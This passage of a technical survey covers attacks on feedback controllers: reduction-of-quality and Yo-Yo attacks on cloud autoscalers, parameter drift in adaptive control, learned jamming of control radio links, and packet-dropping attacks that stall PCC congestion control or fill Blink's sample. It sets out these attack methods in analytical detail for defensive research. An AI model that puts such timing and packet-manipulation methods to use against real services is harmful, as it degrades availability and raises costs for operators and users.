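That arithmetic is sound, but a later paper, *Reduction of Quality (RoQ) Attacks on Internet End-Systems* (2005), casts doubt on the protection. Guirguis, Bestavros and colleagues studied a web server that turns requests away when it gets too busy. They classify its controller as multiplicative in both directions, but in their analysis it was still open to attack. A burst pushes the server to full utilisation, where it also works less efficiently. The controller then lowers the share of requests it admits by the same step each time, because measured utilisation cannot exceed 100%, however long the backlog. With a target of 70% and a gain of 0.1, each step is three percentage points, and the server keeps refusing legitimate users until the backlog clears.

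So changing the rule may sacrifice fairness without adding much protection. The comparison is loose, though. The controller changes the admitted share in additive steps, and it counts as multiplicative only because it multiplies that share by the arrival rate. A setup with one server also doesn't test fairness between competing senders. Neither paper rules out a more elaborate rule that is both fair and quick to recover.

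### Oscillation in cloud autoscaling

An autoscaler adds machines to an online service when load is high and removes them when it is low. Its feedback delay is long because a new virtual machine can take between 1 and 13 minutes to start, according to measurements cited in *DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism* (Cohen Gadol, 2016).

A badly set autoscaler can oscillate even without an attacker. *Auto-scaling Web Applications in Clouds* (Qu, Calheiros and Buyya, 2016) describes a rule that adds a machine when utilisation passes 70% and removes one when it drops below 50%. If a single machine is at 71%, the rule adds a second. Each then runs at about 35%, so the rule removes one and the other returns to 71%. The cycle repeats even though the load never changes.

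Going from n machines to n + 1 multiplies utilisation by n/(n + 1). Two machines at 71% become three at 47%, which is also below the lower threshold, but three machines at 71% become four at 53%, which is above it, so the rule makes no further change. The same settings can therefore cycle in a small deployment and stay stable in a larger one. An outsider could start the cycle by adding a small constant load that raises a machine from its normal 65% to 71%. The usual remedy is a minimum wait between scaling actions, which also slows the response to real demand.

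Some autoscalers also magnify short bursts. Park (2026), in *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities*, simulated one that looks back over a period, takes the highest reading in it and computes

new number of machines = present number × highest reading / target, rounded up.

An autoscaler with a target utilisation of 50% keeps four machines running when their utilisation is 40%. If the reading reaches 100% for one second, the scaling rule returns eight. Park fed the autoscaler measurements taken during faults and floods, and found that decisions about the number of machines were more sensitive to brief anomalies than decisions about their size, particularly near a threshold. The autoscaler chose too much capacity in some cases and too little in others. For example, extra network delay left processors waiting, so the servers appeared idle and the autoscaler chose too little capacity.

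### Attacks that alternate the load

Cloud providers recommend autoscaling as a defence against floods of traffic, reasoning that the victim will pay for extra machines but stay online. Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides (2017), in *DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms*, showed on Amazon's cloud that an attacker can both overload a service and raise its bill by alternating bursts of traffic with silence, which they called the Yo-Yo attack. The service is overloaded while new machines are starting. Once they are running, the attacker stops, and the victim pays for idle machines until the autoscaler removes them, after which the attacker starts the next burst.

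Cohen Gadol's thesis, part of the same project, classes this as a reduction-of-quality attack and compares two scaling policies. A step-by-step autoscaler adds a machine or two and checks again, while an all-at-once autoscaler estimates the whole shortfall and adds every machine together. The all-at-once policy ends an ordinary overload sooner, but Cohen Gadol found it more vulnerable to alternating load. Under both policies, the bill grows in proportion to the size of the burst. The average overload also grows in proportion under the all-at-once policy, but only logarithmically under the step-by-step policy. A burst against the all-at-once policy needs to last only until the autoscaler triggers the scale-up, so the new machines come into service after the burst has ended. Against the step-by-step policy, the attacker has to keep sending for much longer to make the autoscaler add the same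 number of machines.

Containers are lighter than virtual machines and start in seconds, but they still run on virtual machines that take minutes to start. Kubernetes, the most common system for running containers, fills its existing machines first and then has to start more. To test whether containers solve the problem, Ben David and Bremler-Barr (2021), in *Kubernetes Autoscaling*, sent extra traffic to Kubernetes on Google's cloud at 20 times the normal load, either steadily or for a third of the time. They measured economic damage as the average number of extra machines relative to a normal level, and performance damage as the average extra response time relative to a normal level.

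| Attack | Average attack traffic (normal load = 1) | Economic damage | Performance damage | Economic potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flood, Kubernetes | 20 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Alternating load, Kubernetes | about 6.7 | 5 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| Alternating load, virtual machines only | about 6.7 | 5 | 1.66 | 0.75 |

Alternating the load more than doubled the economic potency, although the steady flood produced a larger bill. Using containers reduced the slowdown but not the cost. The target was a single simple web server built for the test, so the ratios could be quite different for a real application. Bremler-Barr and Czeizler (2023) have since applied the idea to applications made of many small services that scale separately.

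The oscillation here is also forced, unlike the cycle in Qu and colleagues' example. Better thresholds would stop that cycle, but an autoscaler with sensible thresholds still follows the load up and down.

### What is known about learned autoscalers

No published test appears to have put a learned autoscaler under an alternating load. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It recorded predictions in advance, then tested three learned systems, including an autoscaler that keeps learning while it runs, under late measurements, heavier workloads and falsified observations.

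When every measurement was 10 seconds old, the learned autoscaler beat a simple threshold rule by 965 units of cost. The threshold rule swung between the smallest and largest permitted number of copies of the service, and load repeatedly reached about three times capacity. The rule coped with delays of up to 2 seconds but failed at 5 seconds and above, much as the gain and delay limit would suggest, although the rule is not linear. Khilji and colleagues then replaced it with an equivalent of the standard Kubernetes controller, which ignores small deviations and is slow to remove capacity. That controller did not oscillate, and the learned autoscaler's lead shrank to 23 units. With fresh measurements, the standard controller's cost was about 32 units lower than the learned autoscaler's. The result also depends on whether the learned autoscaler keeps learning, since a version that had stopped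 lost to the simple threshold rule by 234 units with the 10-second delay.

Falsified observations changed the learned autoscaler's decision on 21% of steps, but raised its cost relative to either rival by only about 5 units. Khilji and colleagues saw the same pattern in the other two systems and could not explain it. They tested one possible explanation on one of the systems, that many actions are nearly as good as each other and so a wrong choice seldom matters, but found no support for it. An alternating attack would be a different test, because the measurements would be true and the harm would come from the timing. A learned controller might learn to predict the next burst and have machines ready, which would protect users but still mean paying for the extra machines.

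Learning can also affect an autoscaler indirectly, through a classifier that changes its limits. In *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes*, Chan, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise hostile requests and let it lower the maximum number of containers from five to one, so that an attacker could not run up costs. In one set of tests, 12% of requests were hostile. With the threshold for lowering the limit set at 10%, the service shrank to one container under heavy load, and server errors averaged 1,434 per run. With the threshold at 20%, the limit stayed at five and errors averaged 489. Both averages are below 1% of the 200,000 requests in a run, but at the lower threshold the hostile traffic caused the defence to remove capacity when ordinary users needed it. The limit rose again once the classifier detected fewer attacks, so an attacker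 who knew this could presumably lower and raise capacity at will, though Chan and colleagues did not test this.

### Learning when to interrupt a control link

All these attacks depend on timing, but an attacker seldom knows how fast the target recovers. Guirguis and colleagues suggested in 2004 that the attacker could use a feedback loop, measuring how much the bursts degrade an ordinary connection and adjusting them in response. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, trained a neural network to choose the timing.

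The attacks targeted simulated machines that need constant correction: an upright pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a drone. The controller sends its commands by radio, and while the attacker jams the channel, the motors hold the last command that got through. At each decision, the attacker chooses how long to jam, if at all. Training rewarded it for raising a Lyapunov function V and for causing a crash, and penalised it for time spent jamming. The researchers compared this learned attacker with one that jams at fixed intervals and a greedy one that predicts V one step ahead and jams whenever V would rise. They left the learned attacker free to jam even when V would not rise at the next step, because some interruptions near the balance point are needed to start a fall but do not raise V immediately.

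Each machine had four controllers, one standard hand-designed controller and three learned ones that save radio time by sending commands only as often as necessary. The learned attacker caused a crash in every run against all twelve, although one also failed in 31% of runs with no attack. Against the drone's standard controller, the greedy attacker failed to cause a crash in 42% of runs, and the learned attacker needed a little over a third of the jamming time that either of the other attackers used in its successful runs. But on the pendulum the learned attacker used no less jamming time than the greedy one, and against two of the drone's learned controllers, jamming at fixed intervals took less time. Haroon and colleagues attribute the large gain on the drone to the several ways it can fail, by tilting or by drifting too far sideways or vertically, which give a well-timed attack more to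 exploit.

They also derived a minimum for the amount of jamming. If one time step without fresh commands can multiply a deviation by at most G, it multiplies V by at most G². Getting from a starting value V₀ to the crash level V_c therefore takes at least

N = ln(V_c/V₀) / (2 ln G)

steps of jamming. For the pendulum, G is 1.22 and ln(V_c/V₀) is 3.29, which gives 8.3, so no attack shorter than nine steps can succeed in the linear model. In the full simulation, an unbroken jam had to last 30 steps to bring down 95% of runs. The formula is a safe floor but a poor forecast.

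The same reasoning favours one continuous interruption over several short ones, since V falls each time a command gets through. A reduction-of-quality attack instead uses separate bursts, because the gaps between them reduce the resources the attacker needs. An inverted pendulum falls over when left alone, so the attacker only has to push it past the point of recovery once, and the result is a crash rather than an oscillation.

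Adding noise to the attacker's observations of the drone, or hiding the drone's speed, did not prevent any crashes. But the attacker had trained in simulation against the same controller it later faced, and none of the machines was a communication network. The controllers also stayed fixed while the attacker learned. Haroon and colleagues leave the case where both learn at once to later work.

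## When adaptation itself becomes unstable

An adaptive controller changes its own gain as it runs, unlike the fixed controllers that Haroon and colleagues attacked. It usually does so because its designer did not know how strongly the plant would respond. This adds a second, slower feedback loop around the first, in which the error changes the gain, which in turn changes the error. The slow loop can push the gain past the stability limit while the fast loop still appears to work well.

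### A gain that keeps rising

Take the toy sender in its step-by-step form, with one step of feedback delay, so that the loop is stable only while the gain g is below 1. Now let the gain grow with the squared error:

x(k+1) = x(k) − g(k) × x(k−1) + w  
g(k+1) = g(k) + γ × x(k)²

Here x is the queue's distance from its target, w is a disturbance and γ sets the speed of adaptation. The gain rises while the queue is off target and stays constant while it is on target.

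Suppose that other traffic takes 1% of the link, which adds one packet to the queue per step. With a fixed gain the queue would settle at a distance of w/g from its target, or 5 packets at g = 0.2. That error is harmless, but it never reaches zero, so the gain never stops rising. Each step adds about γ(w/g)², and summing the steps gives

g³ ≈ g₀³ + 3γw² × (number of steps).

With γ = 0.0001 and ten steps a second, the loop develops like this:

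| Time (seconds) | Gain | Distance from target (packets) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 19 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 69 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 168 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 331 | 1.0 | 1 |

For five and a half minutes the queue moves closer to its target, and an operator would see performance improve. Once g exceeds 1, any small ripple grows instead of dying out. The ripple adds to the squared error, which makes the gain rise faster, and the loop diverges. Halving the disturbance only delays the instability, to about 22 minutes.

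A stability proof exists for this kind of law, but it assumes that there is no disturbance. In continuous time and without delay, the loop is dx/dt = (a − g)x + w, with a unknown, and dg/dt = γx². Choose any gain g* larger than a, and let V = x² + (g − g*)²/γ. Then

dV/dt = −2(g* − a)x² + 2xw.

If w is zero, V never rises, so x and g stay bounded and x goes to zero. But nothing pulls g towards any particular value, because dV/dt is zero whenever x is zero, for any g. If w is not zero, the last term in dV/dt outweighs the first when x is small, and g can drift. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes this parameter drift as a form of wind-up, in which an integrator keeps adding up an error it cannot remove.

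Drift is useful to an attacker because the disturbance can be tiny and its effect continues after it stops. If the extra traffic stops after five minutes, a controller with a fixed gain returns to normal, but the adaptive controller's gain stays just below 1, where one more step of feedback delay would destabilise the loop.

### The Rohrs counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved several adaptive laws stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that the proofs needed exact knowledge of a structural property of the plant, its relative degree, which nobody has for a physical system. Their example was

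y = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229) × u,

where u is the controller's action and y the output. The designer knows about the slow first factor and neglects the second, which describes fast, well-damped dynamics that hardly affect slow signals.

The controller computes u = k_r × r + k_y × y, where r is the command and y is the plant's output. It adjusts the gains k_r and k_y to make y match the output of a reference model that responds three times as fast as the slow part of the plant. Each gain changes at a rate proportional to the tracking error times the signal that gain multiplies. The simulations started from k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65.

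If the slow factor were the whole plant, the loop would be stable at any negative k_y. With the fast factor included, the limit calculated from the plant's equation is about −17, where the loop oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, or roughly two and a half cycles per second.

| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Length of run (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | 20 | diverged |
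| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | 20 | settled |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 | diverged |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 | drifted, then diverged |
| 0 | constant, 3 | 1,120 | drifted, then diverged |

The loop becomes unstable through two mechanisms. At 16.1 radians a second, the plant's lag makes the correction reinforce the swing, and the adaptation makes the swing grow in proportion to time until the loop runs away. In the first run, this happened while both gains were still at values that would have been stable if held fixed. At other frequencies, a persistent disturbance causes drift. With the command at zero, the law for k_y becomes the squared-error law of the toy sender, and by the same arithmetic k_y should pass −17 after about 800 seconds. This fits the last run, in which the output settled with a steady error for a long time before the loop diverged.

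Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so filtering delays failure but does not prevent it. When they made the neglected dynamics less well damped, a disturbance of 0.1 caused failure about as quickly as 0.5 had before, because the gain did not have to drift as far. They traced both mechanisms to the adaptation itself. Its output can grow without limit relative to its input, which means it has no finite gain, so the small-gain theorem cannot guarantee that the loop is stable.

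In an earlier version of their paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive control algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. They softened this in the published version, accepting the algorithms where a known stable backup controller can take over.

Karl Johan Åström gave a different explanation in a commentary printed after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues. A constant command provides only one fact about the plant, but the controller adjusts two gains. In this example, the output matches a constant command whenever k_r = 0.5 − k_y. The starting gains, k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, are almost exactly on that line, and so are 17.5 and −17, which are at the edge of instability. Both pairs perform equally well on a constant command, so nothing stops a disturbance from pushing the gains along the line.

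### Bursting

Åström's line also helps explain bursting, in which an adaptive loop stays quiet for a long time, oscillates briefly and goes quiet again. While the gains drift along the line, the output stays correct. Once they pass the edge of stability, the loop begins to oscillate. The oscillation makes the signals vary, so the tracking error now depends on both gains separately, and the adaptation may pull them back to stable values. If it does, the oscillation dies out, the signals become constant, and the drift starts again.

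Whether the gains recover depends on the adaptation law and the plant. The squared-error law cannot lower its gain, so it diverges. The gains also failed to recover in the simulations by Rohrs and colleagues. In both cases, the controller would have appeared stable in a test that ended during the quiet period.

### Four remedies and their costs

The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists the ideal theory's assumptions, including an exactly known feedback delay, and then covers modified adaptation laws for plants that don't meet them. Three of the classical modifications are easy to try on the toy sender.

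A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small. Leakage steadily pulls the gain back towards zero, changing the law to g(k+1) = (1 − σ)g(k) + γx(k)². Projection keeps the gain within a range fixed in advance. The table shows where the gain settles under each law, with a dead zone of 2 packets, σ = 0.0008 and a projection ceiling of 0.8. At a gain of 1 or more, the loop has reached its stability limit.

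| Disturbance (packets per step) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Leakage | 0 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| Projection | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The dead zone prevents drift only if the designer knows how large the disturbance can get, and an attacker can send more than the designer assumed. It also leaves a permanent error of up to 2 packets. Leakage degrades more slowly than the dead zone does as the disturbance grows, but the gain decays during quiet periods, so the sender barely reacts to the next surge.

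On a plant that is unstable without control, this forgetting can itself cause bursts. One example is the loop dx/dt = (1 − g)x and dg/dt = x² − 0.01g, where x is the deviation, g is the gain and there is no disturbance. If the gain starts at 1.8 and the deviation at 0.1, the deviation almost vanishes and the gain leaks away. A little over two minutes later, when the gain has fallen to about 0.5, the deviation jumps to about 0.5 within seconds and drives the gain back up to about 1.5. Later bursts are smaller, and the deviation eventually settles at a permanent error of 0.1. Each burst here is a single excursion to one side, but with feedback delay it could be an oscillation.

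Projection protects the loop against every disturbance in the table, but only because the ceiling is below the stability limit. If an attacker adds a second step of feedback delay, the limit falls to 0.618 and a ceiling of 0.8 no longer protects the loop. If the designer knows a suitable range, the guarantee is strong. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved that projection keeps every signal bounded under any command, for a class of neglected dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. Bounded signals can still be very large. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, notes that finding practically useful stability margins remained an open problem long after the early 1980s, and proposes a solution for linear plants whose states can all be measured.

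The fourth remedy, a sufficiently varied input, removes the ambiguity that Åström pointed out. Write φ for the list of signals that the gains multiply. The input is persistently exciting if, for some fixed T and α > 0,

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI over every interval of length T,

where I is the identity matrix. In words, within every such interval the signals vary in enough independent ways to determine every gain. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* credits this condition with preventing bursting and making the loop robust to disturbances. The cost is that somebody must keep disturbing the system on purpose. Rohrs and colleagues add that the variation has to be at low frequencies and strong enough to swamp the disturbance, and that the modelling error the loop then tolerates may still be extremely small. Åström's alternative was to monitor the input and switch adaptation off when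 it is too uniform. An attacker who can keep the input uniform could then presumably keep the controller from adapting.

Combining remedies can give more than any one of them. Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, let a single gain ρ grow only while an error measure V is above a chosen level ε:

dρ/dt = Γ × max(V − ε, 0).

Γ sets the speed of adaptation. Unlike the toy sender, the controller responds more than proportionally to large errors. V provably ends up at or below ε and the gain stops growing, even when no bound on the disturbance or the plant's parameters is known. In a simulation with a persistent sinusoidal disturbance, a standard adaptive controller drifted without leakage, and with leakage it failed to bring the state close to zero. The new controller avoided both problems. But the theorem assumes that the plant has exactly the stated form,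 in which a higher gain always helps. The theorem doesn't cover feedback delay or neglected fast dynamics, which are what made drift dangerous.

### The exact price of not knowing one number

These guarantees establish that signals stay bounded, or where they end up, and leave open how bad things can get on the way. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, answered that question exactly for the system

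x(t+1) = a × x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with x(0) = 0.

The attacker chooses the disturbance w, of size at most 1, and also the constant a, anywhere between −Δ and Δ. The controller knows Δ but not a. The smallest worst-case peak that any controller can guarantee is

1 + Δ.

The best controller keeps the interval of values of a that are consistent with everything it has measured, and acts as if a were the midpoint. In the worst case for Δ = 5, the attacker first pushes the state from 0 to 1. Because the state was 0, this reveals nothing about a, so the interval is still −5 to 5 and the controller does nothing. The attacker then uses a = 5 and another push of 1, which takes the state to 6. The controller infers that a lies between 5 and 7, and since a cannot exceed 5, it must be 5. From then on the controller cancels the plant's behaviour completely, and the state never exceeds 1 again.

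A subtler attack does no better. If a is 3, the same two pushes take the state to 4 and narrow the controller's range for a to between 3 and 5. The controller uses 4 as its estimate, which is wrong by 1, so the next state can be as far out as −5. But the state of 4 also makes the next measurement four times as informative. Ho proved that the attacker can never enlarge the state without giving away information at a matching rate.

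The result conflicts with the advice to keep the input varied. A test signal of size η, sent while the state is at rest, raises the worst case to at least 1 + (1 + η)Δ. When Δ = 5 and η = 1, the worst case rises from 6 to at least 11. The attacker adds to the test signal, and the unknown a multiplies the sum before the controller can learn anything from it. A controller that experiments for a while and then fixes its gain also has a worst case of at least 11. If its test signals never exceed 1, the attacker can cancel each one, so the controller learns nothing and the worst case is unbounded.

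The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Ho judges a controller only by the highest peak, and cites work in which the best controller does experiment because the penalty accumulates over time. Ho's plant also has no neglected dynamics, so a strong correction is not dangerous. A designer who is worried about drift may reasonably choose differently from one who is worried about a single large excursion.

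All of this depends on a staying constant. If the attacker may choose a new value between −Δ and Δ at every step, past measurements don't help the controller predict the next value, and the worst case is finite only when Δ is below 1. At Δ = 5, the attacker can always pick the sign of a that adds to the controller's action, so the state grows at least as fast as 1, 6, 31, 156. When Δ is below 1, the state stays bounded even if the controller does nothing. Learning therefore makes no difference to whether the worst case is bounded when a varies this freely.

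An attacker who can repeatedly change how a network responds may therefore be more dangerous to an adaptive controller than one who only adds traffic. But real parameters seldom jump across their whole range at every step, and Ho's result leaves open what happens when the changes are smaller or less frequent. It also assumes exact measurements and unlimited control action, so it does not cover falsified measurements or a sender whose rate cannot fall below zero. For n dimensions, Ho conjectures that the peak grows roughly as Δⁿ.

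### What carries over to neural controllers

A neural controller often faces an unknown function, which is much harder to learn than an unknown number. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) replaces a × x(t) with an arbitrary function f whose slope is at most L, apart from a fixed allowance for small jumps. If L is below a threshold, a single feedback rule keeps the state bounded for every such function and every bounded disturbance. At or above the threshold, every rule lets the state go to infinity for at least one such function, even without a disturbance.

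In one dimension the threshold is 3/2 + √2, about 2.91. It drops below 1.15 in 100 dimensions and below 1.02 in 1,000. A plant with a slope under 1 stays bounded without control, so in high dimensions feedback adds very little if the controller knows nothing else about the plant.

Liu's limit applies to every rule that turns past measurements into actions, including a neural network that learns as it runs. The limit is a worst case over all possible functions, and engineers usually know more about the function they are dealing with. A plain queue has a slope of exactly 1, which is within the limit in every dimension, but Liu's model has no feedback delay.

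Proofs that a particular neural controller is stable depend on which weights it adjusts. If only the last layer changes, the network's output is

θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θₙφₙ(x),

where the earlier layers fix the functions φ and the controller adjusts the weights θ. The output is linear in the adjustable weights, as in classical adaptive control, so the same kind of Lyapunov function works. The same weakness comes with it, because a persistent disturbance can make the weights drift. The remedies carry over too, and leakage corresponds to a standard device in machine learning, a penalty on large weights.

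When the earlier layers also learn, the output is no longer linear in the weights. The derivative of the Lyapunov function then contains a term that the usual kinds of update rule cannot cancel. As of 2021, *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* reported very few solutions for this case. It also describes feedback delay, which every network has, as considerably harder to handle than a bounded disturbance. No published proof appears to cover a controller that adjusts all its layers while it runs, acts on delayed measurements and faces an attacker. Online learners such as PCC do not update a gain from the error, so neither the drift calculation nor the classical remedies apply to them directly.

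## Misleading controllers that decide from live traffic

In the 1960s, people made free long-distance calls with "blue boxes", devices that played the tones telephone exchanges used to start and end calls. This worked because the tones travelled on the same line as the caller's voice, and telephone companies eventually stopped it by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Meier and colleagues use this history to explain a weakness in networks that adapt to their own traffic. Conventional routers choose routes from messages they exchange with each other, so an attacker has to interfere with those messages to influence the choice. If a router chooses routes by measuring ordinary packets, anyone who can send packets through it can influence its controller's input.

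TCP senders have always inferred congestion from the loss and delay of their own packets, because both are properties of the traffic itself. By 2019, when Meier and colleagues published their analysis, researchers had also begun proposing to choose routes and video quality this way.

### Rate trials without a winner

Performance-oriented Congestion Control (PCC) finds its sending rate by experiment. Dong, Li and colleagues (2015) described the original version in *PCC*. The sender tries r(1 + ε) and r(1 − ε), where r is its current rate and ε starts at 1%, and scores each trial for high throughput and low loss. It runs two such pairs of trials, in random order within each pair, and changes its rate only if the same direction scores better in both. Otherwise, it returns to r and widens ε by one percentage point, up to 5%, so that noise does not keep it at a poor rate.

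An attacker on the path can see how fast each trial is and drop packets to cancel the difference in score. The designers' starting point for the score was

score = x(1 − L) − xL = x(1 − 2L),

where x is the sending rate and L is the share of packets lost. On an uncongested link, trials at 101 and 99 packets per second score 101 and 99, so the sender speeds up. If the attacker drops 1% of the packets in the faster trial, its score falls to about 99 and neither direction looks better. After four undecided rounds the trials are at 105 and 95, and the attacker has to drop almost 5% of the faster trial's packets to keep the scores level. The published score adds a steep penalty near 5% loss, which changes these figures but not the principle.

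Meier and colleagues argue from PCC's rules, without reporting measurements, that the sender would keep swinging by 5% either side of a rate it cannot improve. Randomising the order of the trials does not prevent this, because it protects only against disturbances unrelated to the trials, and this attacker reacts to the rate itself. Dong and colleagues prove that senders sharing one congested link end up within about 2% of a single fair rate, but their proof does not cover this attack because it assumes that the losses come from congestion.

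The attack needs more precision than the argument implies. The 2015 rules set no minimum difference between scores, so if the scores are merely close, noise decides each pair with even odds. The two pairs then agree half the time, and when they do, the sender moves in a random direction. The chance of four undecided rounds in a row is one in sixteen. To hold the sender at the 5% limit, the attacker would have to match the scores exactly or make the two pairs give opposite results every time.

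If the attack worked as described, it would produce a forced oscillation in PCC's sending rate. The swings are PCC's own trials, but they stay wide only while the attacker keeps hiding which rate is better. Once the attacker stops, the next trials show which rate is better and the sender can converge. A swing of 5% is also small compared with the sawtooth of an ordinary TCP sender. The greater harm may be that the sender is stuck at a low rate. A sender held at 20 packets per second on a link with room for 100 loses four-fifths of its possible throughput.

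Meier and colleagues add that an attacker could do this to many PCC connections with the same destination, making the traffic there fluctuate enough to be hard to manage. The size of the combined swing depends on the connections' timing. If 1,000 connections of 10 megabits per second each try the higher rate together and then the lower one, their total of 10,000 megabits per second swings by 500 in each direction. If their timing is independent, most of the swings cancel and the total typically varies by about 16 megabits per second, because independent fluctuations grow with the square root of their number. PCC randomises both the order and the length of its trials, so independent timing is more likely unless the attacker finds a way to synchronise the connections.

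Meier and colleagues suggest that PCC check whether losses always fall in the faster trials or always in the slower ones, and that it limit how far apart the trial rates can get. Both defences have drawbacks. A full link also drops more packets in the faster trials, so the check can mistake ordinary congestion for an attack. PCC moves the rates further apart because noise hides small differences, so a limit could make it harder to tell which rate is better.

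### PCC's successors

A new version of PCC already existed when Meier and colleagues analysed the first. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *PCC Vivace*, replaced the growing trial step with a fixed one of 5%. Vivace also uses the size of the difference in score as well as its sign. From scores u₁ at the higher rate and u₂ at the lower one, it estimates a slope,

γ = (u₁ − u₂) / (2εr),

and changes its rate in proportion. An attacker who equalises the scores makes γ zero, so the rate stays where it is. The attack can no longer widen the trials, but Vivace's normal trials are already as wide as the attack could make them in the first version.

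An attacker can also exploit the slope, because a false score can now affect how far the rate moves. A burst of losses during one trial can produce a huge slope by accident, so Dong and colleagues initially capped each change at 5% of the rate. The cap rises by ten percentage points each time the sender hits it again in the same direction, so three capped cuts in a row would take a rate of 100 down to about 61. Vivace also repeats a pair of trials if sending faster appears to reduce loss, since that is rarely a real effect. An attacker who drops packets in the faster trial would not trigger this check, because the result looks like normal congestion.

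Vivace's "no-regret" guarantee does not protect it from the equalising attacker. Under the guarantee, the sender's choices score no worse in the long run than the best single fixed rate would have, even if an adversary chooses the network conditions. But as Dong and colleagues point out, the comparison uses the conditions the sender actually met, not those it would have met at other rates. The equalising attacker changes the conditions in response to the rate. The guarantee can therefore hold for a sender stuck at a fifth of the link's capacity, because no other rate would have scored better under the recorded conditions. The guarantee also applies to an idealised algorithm whose steps shrink towards zero. The working version departs from this, partly because tiny steps would make a sender slow to use newly free capacity.

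The next version, *PCC Proteus* (Meng, Rozen Schiff and colleagues, 2020), runs three pairs of trials and follows the majority. This removes the deadlock, since three votes cannot tie unless a pair comes out exactly even. The change was meant to help senders on noisy wireless links, where the older rule kept repeating its trials. But if an attacker keeps the scores close, the majority rule would presumably make the rate wander at random. Proteus also discards delay measurements that look like noise. Because this could hide a queue that grows slowly but steadily, Meng and colleagues added a check over six measurement periods to catch it. They describe all these measures as heuristics without performance guarantees, and they tested them against natural noise, with no attacker.

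PCC's designers hoped it would be widely used. APNIC's *It's time to replace TCP with online-learning congestion control* (2018) reported that they had a working version in QUIC, a newer transport protocol, and were developing a Linux kernel module. Firefox's copy of WebRTC, a library for audio and video calls, still includes code for Vivace's score, but this doesn't show that any browser uses it.

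Nobody appears to have published a test of the equalising attack on any version of PCC. Chen and colleagues ran adversarial tests on Orca, Canopy, BBR and TCP Vegas, an older delay-based controller. The most systematic attack on a related design targets BBR, which also experiments with its sending rate. BBR regularly spends about one round trip sending 25% faster than its estimate of the link's capacity, and takes the highest delivery rate of the last ten round trips as the new estimate. It calculates the delivery rate from acknowledgements, so false acknowledgements can corrupt the estimate.

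In *aBBRate*, Peterson, Jero and colleagues built a tool that inferred BBR's current phase from the traffic alone and then altered, delayed or forged acknowledgements. Of 30,297 attack strategies, 8,859 misled BBR about the network. Only 14 of these made it send faster, while 4,025 slowed it down and 4,820 stalled the connection. All the successful attacks needed access to the path. BBR was immune to some attacks that work on older TCP versions, such as splitting or duplicating acknowledgements. A stalled or slowed connection is a bad operating point, so most of these results show misdirection and provide little evidence about stability. The attacks also depend on TCP's unprotected headers. Encrypting acknowledgements would stop the forgeries but not the equalising attack on PCC, which only requires dropping packets.

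### Small errors that starve a sender

Even without an attacker, small measurement errors can mislead a controller whose signal is too compressed. Internet senders must handle rates from kilobits to gigabits per second, and many delay-based controllers map this whole range onto a few milliseconds of queueing delay. *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, 2022) showed that a small error in the estimated delay can then change the rate enormously, enough to leave one sender with almost nothing while another fills the link.

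Loss-based control has a similar weakness. The throughput of Reno, a classic version of TCP, is proportional to 1/√L, where L is the loss rate. If two Reno senders share a link and have loss rates of 0.04% and 0.01%, the first gets half the throughput of the second, though it loses only three more packets in every 10,000. The same kind of steep slope makes a control loop sensitive to its gain, but here it shifts the operating point and need not cause oscillation.

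*FRCC*, by Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, later presented the first congestion controller with a proof that such noise cannot starve a sender. The proof limits how unfair the sharing can become when delays vary. This addresses the underlying sensitivity and could also limit what an attacker gains from small delays. The proof does not cover an attacker who can drop or hold back any amount of traffic, and no controller can maintain throughput under those conditions.

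### Filling the sample in Blink

Internet routers exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which can take minutes to respond to a failure. The recommended wait before a router treats a silent neighbour as down is 90 seconds, and many routers wait 180. *Blink*, by Holterbach, Costa Molero and colleagues, presents a system of the same name for programmable switches that looks for an earlier sign of failure in TCP traffic. When a path fails, many TCP senders start retransmitting at about the same time, and each keeps resending the same packet at growing intervals.

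A switch running Blink monitors a sample of 64 connections for each block of destination addresses. If half of those connections retransmit, the switch moves all the block's traffic to another route. It replaces a connection in the sample once that connection ends or has sent no packets for two seconds, and it clears the whole sample every eight and a half minutes.

These replacement rules favour an attacker. Legitimate connections finish or pause, and their places become free. A malicious connection can stay active, so once it has a place it keeps it until the next reset. Meier and colleagues model the chance that a given place is in malicious hands after time t as

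p = 1 − (1 − q)^(t/T),

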